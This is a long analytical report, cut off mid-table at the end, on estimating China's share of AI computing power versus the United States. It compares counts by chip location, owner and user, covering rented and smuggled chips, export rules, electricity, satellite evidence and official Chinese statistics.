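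Critics argue that rentals have advantages for Washington. An American cloud can be a source of intelligence about Chinese developers, and the government can threaten to cut off their access only while they still have it. Tan also warns that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025, and that cloud companies in Southeast Asia could switch to Chinese chips. The risk of a switch seems small for now because Huawei can't meet demand at home, but it would grow if Chinese production increased.

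Enforcement is a more immediate problem. American auditors have found that BIS struggles to check physical chip exports with its current staff, and a customer's identity is easier to disguise than a shipment of servers. Stan also quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen another agency write a BIS rule, as the Treasury did this time. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers suggest commenting on the threshold and the treatment of linked data centers. Tan had suggested reserving license reviews for clusters large enough to train frontier models, but the threshold BIS chose is only half the size of SK Telecom's cluster.

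### Changes in the market

Nvidia had begun to restrict rentals before the government acted. Downing (2026) reported on November 9, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the company's cloud partners faced a quota requiring 51 percent of use to be non-Chinese. If the quota applies to capacity, a neocloud with 36,000 chips reserved for ByteDance would have to rent at least another 37,500 to customers from elsewhere. Downing also reported a surge in black-market prices for B300 systems in China, which suggests that tighter rental limits may push some buyers toward smuggled chips. Analysts who remove rented chips from China's total should therefore watch for an increase in smuggling.

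Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays an account from three unnamed people that Chinese companies contacted data center operators about reservations and that a major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to secure capacity overseas. The reports appeared on November 12, a week before the rule took effect. A reservation made that week probably adds nothing to the count, because the 90-day period covers only data centers that were already providing the service.

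## Assign the chips by location, by owner and by user

At the end of 2025, China had about 6, 7, 10 or 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, depending on which chips count as Chinese. The lowest figure counts Huawei's chips and the foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally. The highest also counts chips from smaller Chinese makers, smuggled chips and rented chips. The ratio of the rest of the world's computing power to China's was 16 to 1 using the lowest figure and less than 6 to 1 using the highest. China's share has shrunk since the end of 2025. Pilz and Khan's December 2026 study projects an American lead of 11 to 1 by location and 8.1 to 1 by user at the end of 2026.

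### From 6 percent to 15 percent

The table below is this report's own calculation from estimates by Epoch AI and ChinaTalk. It starts from a world stock of 20 million H100e. Epoch AI puts the Chinese-owned share at just over 5 percent, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Legal imports (463,000 H100e) and Huawei's chips (701,000) add up to 1.16 million, or 5.8 percent.

| Step | China (million H100e) | Everyone else (million H100e) | China's share | Ratio |
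|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 | 18.8 | 5.8% | 16 to 1 |
| Add smaller Chinese makers | 1.37 (1.0–1.6) | 18.8 | 7% (5–8%) | 14 to 1 (12–19) |
| Move smuggled chips to China | 2.03 (1.5–3.0) | 18.2 | 10% (8–15%) | 9 to 1 (6–12) |
| Move rented chips to China | 3.05 (2.4–4.3) | 17.1 | 15% (12–21%) | 5.6 to 1 (3.7–7.5) |

The second step adds 204,000 H100e from Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and the other small Chinese designers to both China's total and the world's, because Epoch AI's world total leaves them out. This raises the world total to 20.2 million H100e. The next two steps move smuggled and rented chips from everyone else's total to China's. The world total already includes these chips, because Nvidia recorded them as sales to a server maker or a cloud company.

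If chips assigned to China are not subtracted from the other side's total, some chips are counted twice. The comparison becomes 18.8 million H100e against 3.05 million, or 6.2 to 1 instead of 5.6 to 1, and the two figures add up to 21.9 million, 1.7 million more than exist. A milder version of this mistake is to divide the whole world's stock by China's part of it. ChinaTalk compared its estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China with Epoch AI's 20 million for the world, from which a reader might calculate a ratio of 7 to 1. Subtracting China's chips from the world total first gives about 6 to 1.

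CNAS (2026) objects to selling chips to China partly because each one is one fewer for American companies and their allies. That is true while chips are scarce, but nearly all of the change in the ratio comes from the increase in China's total. Suppose the ratio started at 9 to 1, as in the third row, and China had then received the million H200s that Washington was willing to license. The ratio would have fallen to 6.0 to 1 if Nvidia had made them in addition to its other output, and to 5.7 to 1 if it had taken them from other customers.

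### Carrying the ranges through

Each input has its own 90 percent range, and the simplest way to combine them is to add up all the low ends and all the high ends. ChinaTalk's range for its total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, matches the result of doing this with its four components. The method exaggerates the uncertainty, since all four estimates would have to be far off in the same direction at once. For errors that are independent of each other, the usual rule is:

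combined error = √(error₁² + error₂² + error₃² + error₄²)

In the last row, the high ends exceed the central estimates by 107,000 H100e for legal imports, 196,000 for Chinese-made chips, 940,000 for smuggled chips and 774,000 for rented ones. The formula combines these into an error of 1.24 million, which puts the high end for China at 4.3 million H100e. The same calculation with the low ends puts China's low end at 2.4 million. Adding the four high-end differences instead would give an error of 2.0 million and a high end of 5.1 million. The first row has no range because ChinaTalk gives a range only for all Chinese makers together.

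Smuggling and rentals account for almost all of the uncertainty on the high side. Errors in the two estimates may partly cancel, because some chips, such as Megaspeed's missing ones, could belong to either category without changing China's total when chips are counted by user. But the smuggling range was probably too narrow.

The table's figure for rented chips comes from ChinaTalk and describes early 2026, so it is probably a little high for December 2025. For smuggled chips, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate, which is about 208,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. That difference explains why the table's total is 3.05 million H100e and ChinaTalk's is 2.8 million. In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, the estimates from supply and demand range from 2.5 to 2.8 million.

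### Ratios for the United States, its allies and everyone else

So far the comparison has been between China and everyone else. Splitting "everyone else" requires separate estimates of the American share of computing power, which exist by location and by owner but not by user.

| Rule, end of 2025 | China (million H100e) | US alone | US with its allies | Everything outside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
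| By location | 2.0 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| By owner, without smuggled chips | 1.4 | 11 to 13 to 1 | 11 to 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| By owner, with smuggled chips | 2.0 | 8 to 8.5 to 1 | 8 to 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| By user | 3.1 | — | — | 5.6 to 1 |

The figures for the United States and its allies are lower and upper bounds. The lower bound counts only American chips, and the upper bound treats every country except China as an ally. Nobody has published the allied total needed to work out the actual figure.

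China has 2.0 million H100e whether counted by location or by owner, because the two groups of chips are nearly identical. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't include location, but Epoch thinks most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. Chinese cloud companies have some data centers abroad, so a few Chinese-owned chips should be excluded from the location count. The choice matters much more for dividing chips between the United States and its allies, because American companies own many of the chips in allied countries.

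A count by owner should include smuggled chips, because they have Chinese owners whatever the paperwork shows. Quoting the 5 percent share as China's total leaves out more than 40 percent of the computing power in Chinese hands, because that share omits smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

The location figures may overstate the US total, because customs records can include a chip's arrival in the United States but not its departure. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the restricted chips that end up in China. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e had been re-exported from the United States without a record, the country would have 13.7 million H100e instead of 14.4 million, and its lead by location would be 6.8 to 1 instead of 7.1 to 1.

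The last row has blanks because American companies both rent out chips and rent them from others. To fill in the American figure, an analyst would need to know how much computing power American clouds provide to foreign customers and how much American developers rent from foreign neoclouds. King found no cloud provider that publishes even the amount it provides to Chinese customers, and knows of none that reports it to the US government.

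### Reading other people's ratios

Commentators usually give one number for the American lead, and their numbers differ. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the lead at 9 to 1. Both appeared in the autumn of 2026. A ratio of 7 to 1 fits computing power located in the United States alone at the end of 2025. A ratio of 9 to 1 fits everything located outside China on that date, or the United States alone about halfway through 2026. The two writers could therefore agree on where every chip is and differ only in which locations they count or which date they use.

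*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2, 2026 note from the consultancy Rhodium Group, mixes two of the rules. It counts the United States by location and China by user, comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. At the end of 2025, this method would have given 14.4 million H100e against 3.05 million, or 4.7 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 if both sides were counted by location. That comparison has its uses, but it leaves out American-owned chips abroad and counts some chips for both countries, such as an Oracle chip in the United States that ByteDance rents.

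### Pilz and Khan's projection for the end of 2026

In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, Pilz and Khan project that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 11 times as much AI computing power as China by location and 8.1 times as much by user. The count by user adds to China's total the 1.5 million H100e that they expect Chinese companies to be renting abroad.

The ratio of 11 to 1 is well above the 7 to 1 for the end of 2025. A rough projection of the earlier table shows that a year of unequal growth explains the difference.

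| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World (million H100e) | 20 | about 53 | 2.6-fold |
| In the United States, at 72 percent (million H100e) | 14.4 | about 38 | 2.6-fold |
| In China (million H100e) | 2.0 | 3.2–3.7 | 1.6- to 1.8-fold |
| Rented by Chinese companies (million H100e) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5-fold |
| US to China, by location | 7 to 1 | 10–12 to 1 | |
| Everything outside China to China, by user | 5.6 to 1 | 9–10 to 1 | |

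China's figure for 2026 adds 1.1 million H100e of Chinese-made chips and the 40,000 H200s that reached the mainland. Its range runs from the total if smuggling stopped to the total if smuggling continued at its 2025 pace. The American figure is based on an unchanged US share of 72 percent, which may be slightly low, because China's share has fallen and the combined share of other countries must have risen by the same amount.

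Pilz and Khan's ratio of 11 to 1 is in the middle of the projected range. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the projection relies heavily on Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI thanks Konstantin Pilz for comments on both its ownership data and its smuggling study.

Their 8.1-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese use can also be used to estimate the blanks in the end-of-2025 table. If China has about 3.4 million H100e at home and rents 1.5 million more, it uses 4.9 million, and American users would have about 40 million. That is slightly more than the 38 million H100e located in the United States, which is plausible because American companies also run data centers abroad.

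The ratio by user is the less certain of the two because it depends on the rental estimate. ChinaTalk's range for early 2026 runs from 42 percent below its median to 75 percent above it. Applying the same relative range to 1.5 million H100e gives 0.9 to 2.6 million, which would put the American lead between about 9 to 1 and 6.5 to 1. Both ratios also compare chips by rated arithmetic speed, so they count Huawei's chips at their full rated performance, which the chips may not deliver.

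Pilz and Khan argue for tighter controls. Based on their two ratios, if controls on renting cut Chinese companies off from all their rented chips and they gained none elsewhere, the lead by user would rise from 8.1 to 1 to about 12 to 1. New limits on exports to China would do less in the short run, because Beijing is already keeping most H200s out.

Rhodium Group's scenarios give a similar figure for 2027. If Washington enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses, Rhodium expects the gap to double from 6 times to 12 times. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American hyperscalers, the gap peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030, China's own factories matter as much as American policy.

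| Rhodium's scenario | 2027 | 2030, China expands chip production slowly | 2030, China expands it quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American hyperscalers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement with fast Chinese expansion gives the same ratio, 5 times, as permitted rentals with slow expansion. This qualifies the case for controls, because opponents such as Jensen Huang argue that controls themselves speed up Chinese production. If they are right, the ratio of 17 in the table is unattainable. Rhodium considers a muddled course between strict enforcement and permitted rentals most likely, partly because US officials worry about Chinese retaliation.

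### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Rule | China's computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What could a government seize, or keep running in a war? | Location | 2.0 million H100e |
| Who earns money from the chips? | Owner | 2.0 million H100e |
| Which chips can Washington reach through the law? | Owner, then location | Most of the 1.0 million rented H100e |
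| How much can Chinese companies train and run? | User | 3.1 million H100e |

In a war between the two sides, China would probably lose its rented chips at once and keep the smuggled ones, so the count by location is the right one. The United States would have a 7 to 1 advantage if it could use only the chips on its own territory, and up to 9 to 1 if every other country helped. Overseas chips would be at greater risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries looking for ways to hurt a rival may become increasingly interested in data centers. A military planner should therefore count the chips in third countries separately from the 14.4 million H100e in the United States.

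Rental income goes to whoever owns the chips. A million H100e rented to Chinese companies would bring cloud companies about $25 billion a year at market prices, but a count by user would assign those chips to China, even though Chinese companies would be paying that money. Owners are not the only ones who profit, because lenders and outside investors take a share, and the chip's designer earned its money when it sold the chip.

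Measuring US legal leverage requires counting chips by both owner and location, because the US government can give orders to American companies wherever their chips are and to anyone operating on American soil. Chips in these two groups totaled at least 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. The first group includes Oracle's chips in Malaysia, but neither includes a Japanese neocloud's chips in Osaka. For chips like those, the US government relies mainly on the owner's need for future export licenses.

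American policy has been moving toward counting chips by user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how computing power accumulates and who uses it over time. An agency can enforce a ban on shipments with customs data, but to enforce a limit on use it needs to know what each customer is renting from month to month.

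Training capacity depends on who uses the chips, because a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on owned chips. Even so, the national ratio applies to a single training run only if both countries can concentrate their chips to the same degree. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. American companies compete with each other for chips, customers and staff, so the 17 million H100e are divided among rivals and their clients rather than combined in one machine.

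### Chips that fit the rules badly

Subsidiaries are the most common difficulty in a count by user. ByteDance can sign a contract through a Singaporean company, and an analyst who looked only at the signature would count the chips as Singaporean. The November rule offers a workable test based on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so using an intermediary doesn't change the result. Analysts could adopt the same test, though the corporate records it requires are often secret.

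Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips that a Chinese company owns in Texas would be American by location but Chinese by owner and user. Combining the American total by location with the Chinese total by owner would count them twice.

All three rules miss some arrangements. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. If an American bank runs a Chinese model in an American cloud, the chips are American by location, owner and user, and the table correctly counts them as American. China gains influence from the model but no computing power. Measuring whose models the world uses would require a fourth count, by model, which the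 estimates here cannot provide.

A Chinese developer can also pay an American laboratory for its model's answers and train on them. The laboratory's chips then do part of the computing, but the laboratory still counts as their user. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Washington and American AI companies are now restricting both this kind of access and access to chips. A count of rented chips understates how much China's developers have depended on American computing power and how much they could lose.

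### Should rented chips count for less?

The owner of a rented chip can end the contract, and Washington can pressure the owner. On this view, a rented chip in Johor should count for less than a chip in Shanghai, and the 15 percent share overstates China's position.

Recent events support the objection. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of these operators may therefore stop serving Chinese customers before any official refuses them a license.

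But the size of the discount depends on the period in question. A chip that trained a Chinese model in 2026 contributed as much as any other chip, and the developer keeps the model after the contract ends. Estimates of what China has already been able to do should count rented chips in full. A discount makes sense only for the future, where it can be calculated:

effective rented chips = rented chips × expected share of the period in which they stay available

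Suppose every large rental ended on February 17, 2027, when the grace period for existing services runs out. The rentals would then cover 74 days, or 20 percent, of the year starting December 5, 2026, so 1.5 million rented H100e would do as much work that year as 300,000 permanent ones. If half of the rentals survived, the figure would be 900,000. With everything else held at its level for the end of 2026, the ratio by user between everything outside China and China would be about 13 to 1 if all the rentals ended, 11 to 1 if half survived, and 10 to 1 if all continued.

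Someone could also take away chips that aren't rented, or leave them unrepaired. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and Huawei's output depends partly on foreign memory. American companies' chips in the Gulf or Malaysia need the host government's permission to operate. Discounting only China's rented chips for these risks would make the American lead look larger than discounting all the chips that face them.

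Washington may also prefer not to use its power to cut China off. In Rhodium's first scenario, Washington would send Chinese demand to American hyperscalers. The rented chips would still count toward China's total, but they would be easier to withdraw.

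## Check the count against electricity, satellite images and official figures

China's official statistics imply that the country had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, fairly close to the 2.0 million found by counting chips. This is the best outside evidence that the chip count is roughly right. Data center capacity and satellite images also fit the count, but they would fit quite different totals too. ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads closely matches its own separate count of the chips Chinese companies can use, including rented ones, but only because the estimate assumes that a fifth of those chips are in use at any moment.

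### Electricity

At the end of 2026, the United States will have 2.3 times as much data center capacity as China, based on Everlyn and colleagues' figures of 56 and 24 gigawatts. Its lead in AI computing power, counted by where the chips are located, will be about 11 to 1. The gap in electrical capacity is much smaller because China uses a smaller share of its capacity for AI and its chips do less arithmetic per watt.

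| End of 2026 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center capacity | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |
| AI chips | 38 million H100e | 3.4 million H100e | 11 |
| Assumed power per H100e | 1,000 W | 1,800 W | 0.54 |
| Power needed for AI chips | 38 GW | 6.3 GW | 6 |
| Share of capacity needed for AI | 68% | 26% | 2.6 |

The assumed power use per H100e in China is based partly on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site uses 170 megawatts to run 81,000 H100e, or about 2,100 watts each. Applying that figure to Chinese-made chips and CoreWeave's 1,472 watts to foreign ones gives an average of about 1,800 watts. The figure assumed for the United States lies between CoreWeave's and the 830 watts per H100e of a B300 server.

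The AI shares in the last row come from the chip counts, so they can't confirm those counts, but data center capacity sets an upper limit. At 1,472 watts each, 38 million H100e would use all 56 gigawatts in the United States and leave nothing for ordinary websites and business software. So the American count is plausible only if most of the chips are newer and more efficient than the H100, or if some aren't running yet. Both are probably true, since two-thirds of the growth since 2024 came in the past year and the count includes chips that customers haven't installed. China's 24 gigawatts could run 13 million H100e if every data center were full of AI chips, which is too high a limit to be much use.

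Many Chinese data centers are partly empty. Everlyn and colleagues explain that developers built "retail-first", for many small tenants, and ended up with too much ordinary space and too little for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that modern AI servers are often more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. A vacant hall designed for ordinary servers may therefore lack the power and cooling for AI servers. Everlyn and colleagues still reject the idea that China's data centers are simply empty, and they estimate that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity.

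The 24-gigawatt figure is uncertain, because published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn and colleagues' estimate covers more than 1,000 facilities building by building, which makes it more credible than most. It excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with planned opening dates and another 30 gigawatts that developers have only announced. Including them would raise China's total above America's working capacity.

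### Why power may matter more later

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2026 to 2030. Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would need about 1.8 gigawatts at Horinger's efficiency, a tiny fraction of the capacity China plans to add in one year. Electricity therefore does not limit China's AI computing power today.

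Electricity could limit the growth of America's computing power. The United States is on course to add about 24 million H100e in 2026, which would need some 20 gigawatts even if all of it were as efficient as a B300 server. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Everlyn and colleagues report that China routinely completes a 100-megawatt data center in less than a year. If American companies could power only half of the chips they add in 2026, the lead by location would be about 8 to 1 instead of 11 to 1.

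Plentiful power also lets China make up for weaker chips by running more of them, which will become more useful if the efficiency gap widens. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger suggest it might. A building due to open there in 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips would need about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 2.1 in the existing buildings.

But China can only run the chips it has. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China produced in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Electricity is unlikely to close the gap before then. Some of those who warn most loudly about China's electricity advantage also want something from Washington. OpenAI, for example, said an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership while urging the government to speed up power construction.

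### From cooling towers to chips at Horinger

Satellite images show the equipment that cools a data center's chips, though not the chips themselves. Cottier and Bye used images of this equipment to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China. A data center has to remove about as much heat as its servers produce, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much electrical power the servers can use.

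The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its roofs have few cooling towers and its buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with dense cooling. An analyst who measured only floor space would have included the northern buildings too.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate server power from the cooling units on four buildings | 286 MW |
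| Allow for the reported 76% of racks in use | about 217 MW |
| Leave out one building that isn't operating yet | 170 MW |
| Fill the three others with the chips Huawei was selling four months before each opened | about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs |
| Convert to H100 equivalents | 81,000 H100e (36,000–141,000) |

The images also help show whether a building is running. In one, what seems to be water vapor rises above a cooling tower. Others have colored "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were turning when the satellite passed over. Epoch AI says the first building started operating in June 2025, about 20 months after land clearing began, and expects the fourth to open in late December 2026.

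At 0.76 H100e each, 105,000 Ascend 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e, and the older 910Bs add a little more. Estimating the chips from the site's power is less certain than this conversion, because it uses Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips are inside. The Horinger calculation therefore can't fully confirm those sales estimates.

Checking sales estimates against known data centers can still reveal a problem with the estimates. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger holds roughly a ninth of them. The remaining 800,000 would fill more than seven sites that size. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and found only two other sites, at Wuhu and Ulanqab, that are likely to be as large as Horinger or slightly larger. Most 910Cs must therefore be in smaller data centers or in storage, unless the sales estimate is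 too high. Smaller data centers are a reasonable explanation, but nobody has found enough of them to confirm it.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. It has roughly 1.1 million H100e, about a third of the AI computing power in all of China. The comparison shows the difference between the largest sites, but it is a poor guide to the national ratio, since either country could put its chips in a few large sites or many small ones.

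### Lists of known sites

A list of known sites is a poor basis for comparing countries because it may cover a larger share of one country's computing power than another's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. Those shares apply only to the clusters in the dataset. If the dataset covered half of American performance but only a quarter of Chinese performance, the true ratio would be 2.5 to 1.

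Epoch AI's 2026 tracker of very large data centers would give a very different answer. Liang reports that only three of the 60-odd sites behind the tracker's July total of 12 million H100e were Chinese. If each of the three were as large as Horinger is now, together they would have about 240,000 H100e. The other sites would then have about 50 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and the tracker would include only 7 percent of the computing power in China.

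The difference between 5 to 1 and 50 to 1 comes mostly from which sites are counted. Tracking only very large sites raises the measured share of the country that builds the largest ones, and Chinese sites are also harder to identify. Everlyn and colleagues note that ByteDance, the biggest tenant, is a private company that rents nearly all of its space, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Even when an analyst identifies a building and its owner, someone else may own the chips inside.

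Counting planned buildings can also overstate current computing power. Epoch AI cites an unconfirmed report that the Horinger campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but only three AI buildings were operating there in November 2026.

### China's official figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for computing power used for AI. At a press conference in January 2026, Vice Minister Zhang Yunming put the 2025 total at 1,590 exaFLOPS, or 1,590 billion billion calculations per second (China Daily, 2026). The ministry repeated the figure in its five-year plan for the information and communications industry (2026), but neither statement specified how many bits were used for each number in the calculations.

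That omission changes the answer by a factor of two:

- at 8 bits, 1,590 EFLOPS ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second = 0.8 million H100e
- at 16 bits, 1,590 EFLOPS ÷ 989 trillion operations per second = 1.6 million H100e

The second conversion is right. China's National Data Administration published the same total in June 2026 and specified 16-bit precision, according to Gao (2026) in *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布*.

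The official figure of 1.6 million H100e is about 20 percent below the chip count of 2.0 million. Smuggled chips could explain the difference, since the count without them is 1.37 million and their owners may not report all of them. The government hasn't explained which private data centers it includes or whether it uses dense speeds. If it used the advertised speeds that rely on skipping zeros, the true figure could be as low as 0.8 million, but that seems unlikely because Chinese companies alone are thought to have supplied more.

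Officials have since published several more totals. The table assumes 16-bit precision throughout, although only the December 2025 and July 2026 figures came with a stated precision.

| Date | EFLOPS | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 |

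The June 2025 figure comes from the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), the March 2026 figure from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the June 2026 figure from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026).

Growth in the first half of 2026 supports the estimates of Chinese chip production. The official total rose by 595 EFLOPS, or about 600,000 H100e. Chinese designers were on course to make 1.1 million H100e in the whole year, or 550,000 in six months. The comparison is rough, because chips take months to install and smugglers probably brought in additional chips. But the increase would be hard to reconcile with production several times higher or lower than the estimates.

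The figures match less well for the second half of 2025. The official total doubled, adding about 800,000 H100e, but half of Huawei's estimated output for the year plus six months of smuggling comes to about 520,000. Companies may have installed H20s they had bought earlier, or officials may have begun to count more data centers.

The jump in July 2026 also looks too large for one month. It may reflect a change of source, since the July figure came from the National Data Administration and the June one from the ministry. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) reports that the administration's monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS. The government must have had some other basis for the remaining 41 percent.

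Earlier official figures can't be compared directly with the 1,590 figure. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS, but measured it at 32-bit precision, at which AI chips are far slower than at lower precisions. Fujian government (2025) relayed the ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS for the "intelligent" part of that total. Dividing 1,590 by 90 would suggest that China's AI computing power grew nearly 18-fold in 2025, but most of that increase came from changing the unit.

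### The target for 2030

The Henan government's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) reports in English that the ministry's target is 9,800 EFLOPS. That equals 9.9 million H100e at 16 bits, or 5.0 million at 8 bits. The plan lists the target beside the 2025 figure of 1,590 EFLOPS, so the 16-bit conversion almost certainly applies to both.

Reaching the target of 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030 would take growth of 44 percent a year, far slower than the world's recent growth of 2.5-fold a year. China would then have half as much AI computing power in 2030 as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The target looks cautious, because the official total grew 37 percent in the first six months of 2026. At that pace China would reach the target in late 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes more than 9.9 million H100 equivalents in 2030. The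 target is better read as a level officials are confident of reaching than as a forecast of China's capacity.

### Working backward from AI use

Another check is Corvino's estimate that Chinese companies need 2.8 million H100e. A colleague at ChinaTalk counted a supply of 2.7 million, and the two didn't share their results until both had finished.

Corvino first estimates that inference for Chinese AI services needs about 237,000 H100e working continuously. Business customers account for about 50,000 of that, assuming Chinese companies use 40 percent as much AI as American ones. Recommendation systems for shopping and video need another 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems need 45,000, the figure Corvino is least confident in. Some 300 million casual users of chatbots and AI filters together need only about 1,000.

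Training is harder to express as a number of chips, because a developer may run a cluster for weeks and then stop. Corvino starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises it by half to allow for underreporting. Adding up the likely runs at other laboratories gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent use, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so this training needs about 128,000 H100e.

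| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference chips working at any moment | Sum of the services | 237,000 |
| Inference chips needed, at 55% use | 237,000 ÷ 0.55 | 431,000 |
| Add training chips | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| All chips, at 20% use of the whole fleet | 558,000 ÷ 0.20 | 2.8 million |

The last step multiplies the result by five, on the assumption that it represents 20 percent of the total. Corvino bases the 20 percent on conversations and the range others use, and considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. That range would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's range for the supply count is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the demand estimate would have been consistent with almost any result the supply count could have produced.

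The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines whole-fleet use as the share of all the chips China has bought that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e in the third step already includes idle chips. Only 271,000 H100e are working at a given moment, 237,000 on inference and an average of about 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published total of 2.8 million. Whole-fleet use would have to be just under 10 percent to produce the published total.

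China's official statistics give a much higher rate of use, with Xinhua reporting that the country's computing facilities had an overall utilization rate of 71.4 percent in June 2026. Dividing the 558,000 by that rate would give fewer than 800,000 H100e. But the ministry's announcement didn't define the rate, which could refer to the share of racks in use. That share was about 76 percent in the Horinger area, and a rack full of servers counts as occupied even if its chips are idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), from a Chinese government research institute, found that use varies widely among AI data centers and singled out those built by local governments. A national average would hide much of that variation.

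The workload estimate is more useful as a minimum. If Corvino's list of services is about right, China needs at least 558,000 H100e, and every serious supply estimate is well above that. The minimum will rise quickly. Corvino estimates that if AI use grew fivefold during 2026 and the 20 percent rate stayed the same, China would need 11 million H100e. Chinese companies will have only about 4.9 million at the end of the year, including rented chips, so growth that fast would have to come mostly from keeping chips busier or using more efficient models.

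### The ranking that put the Emirates second

In August 2025, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely shared ranking by the Texas data center company TRG Datacenters, credited the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100e, more than the whole world had at the end of that year. Combs (2025) reported the ranking to newspaper readers in the Gulf in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*. Voronoi (2025), a chart-sharing site, presented the numbers as computing power that countries already had.

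Simple division would have revealed the error. The fastest chips in use provide about 2.5 H100e each, and even an efficient server needs more than 800 watts per H100e.

| Country | H100e in the ranking | Chips | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 5.7 million | 7 | 500 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 | 280 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 | 330 |
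| South Korea | 5.1 million | about 20,000 | about 250 | 590 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 | 830 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 | 720 |

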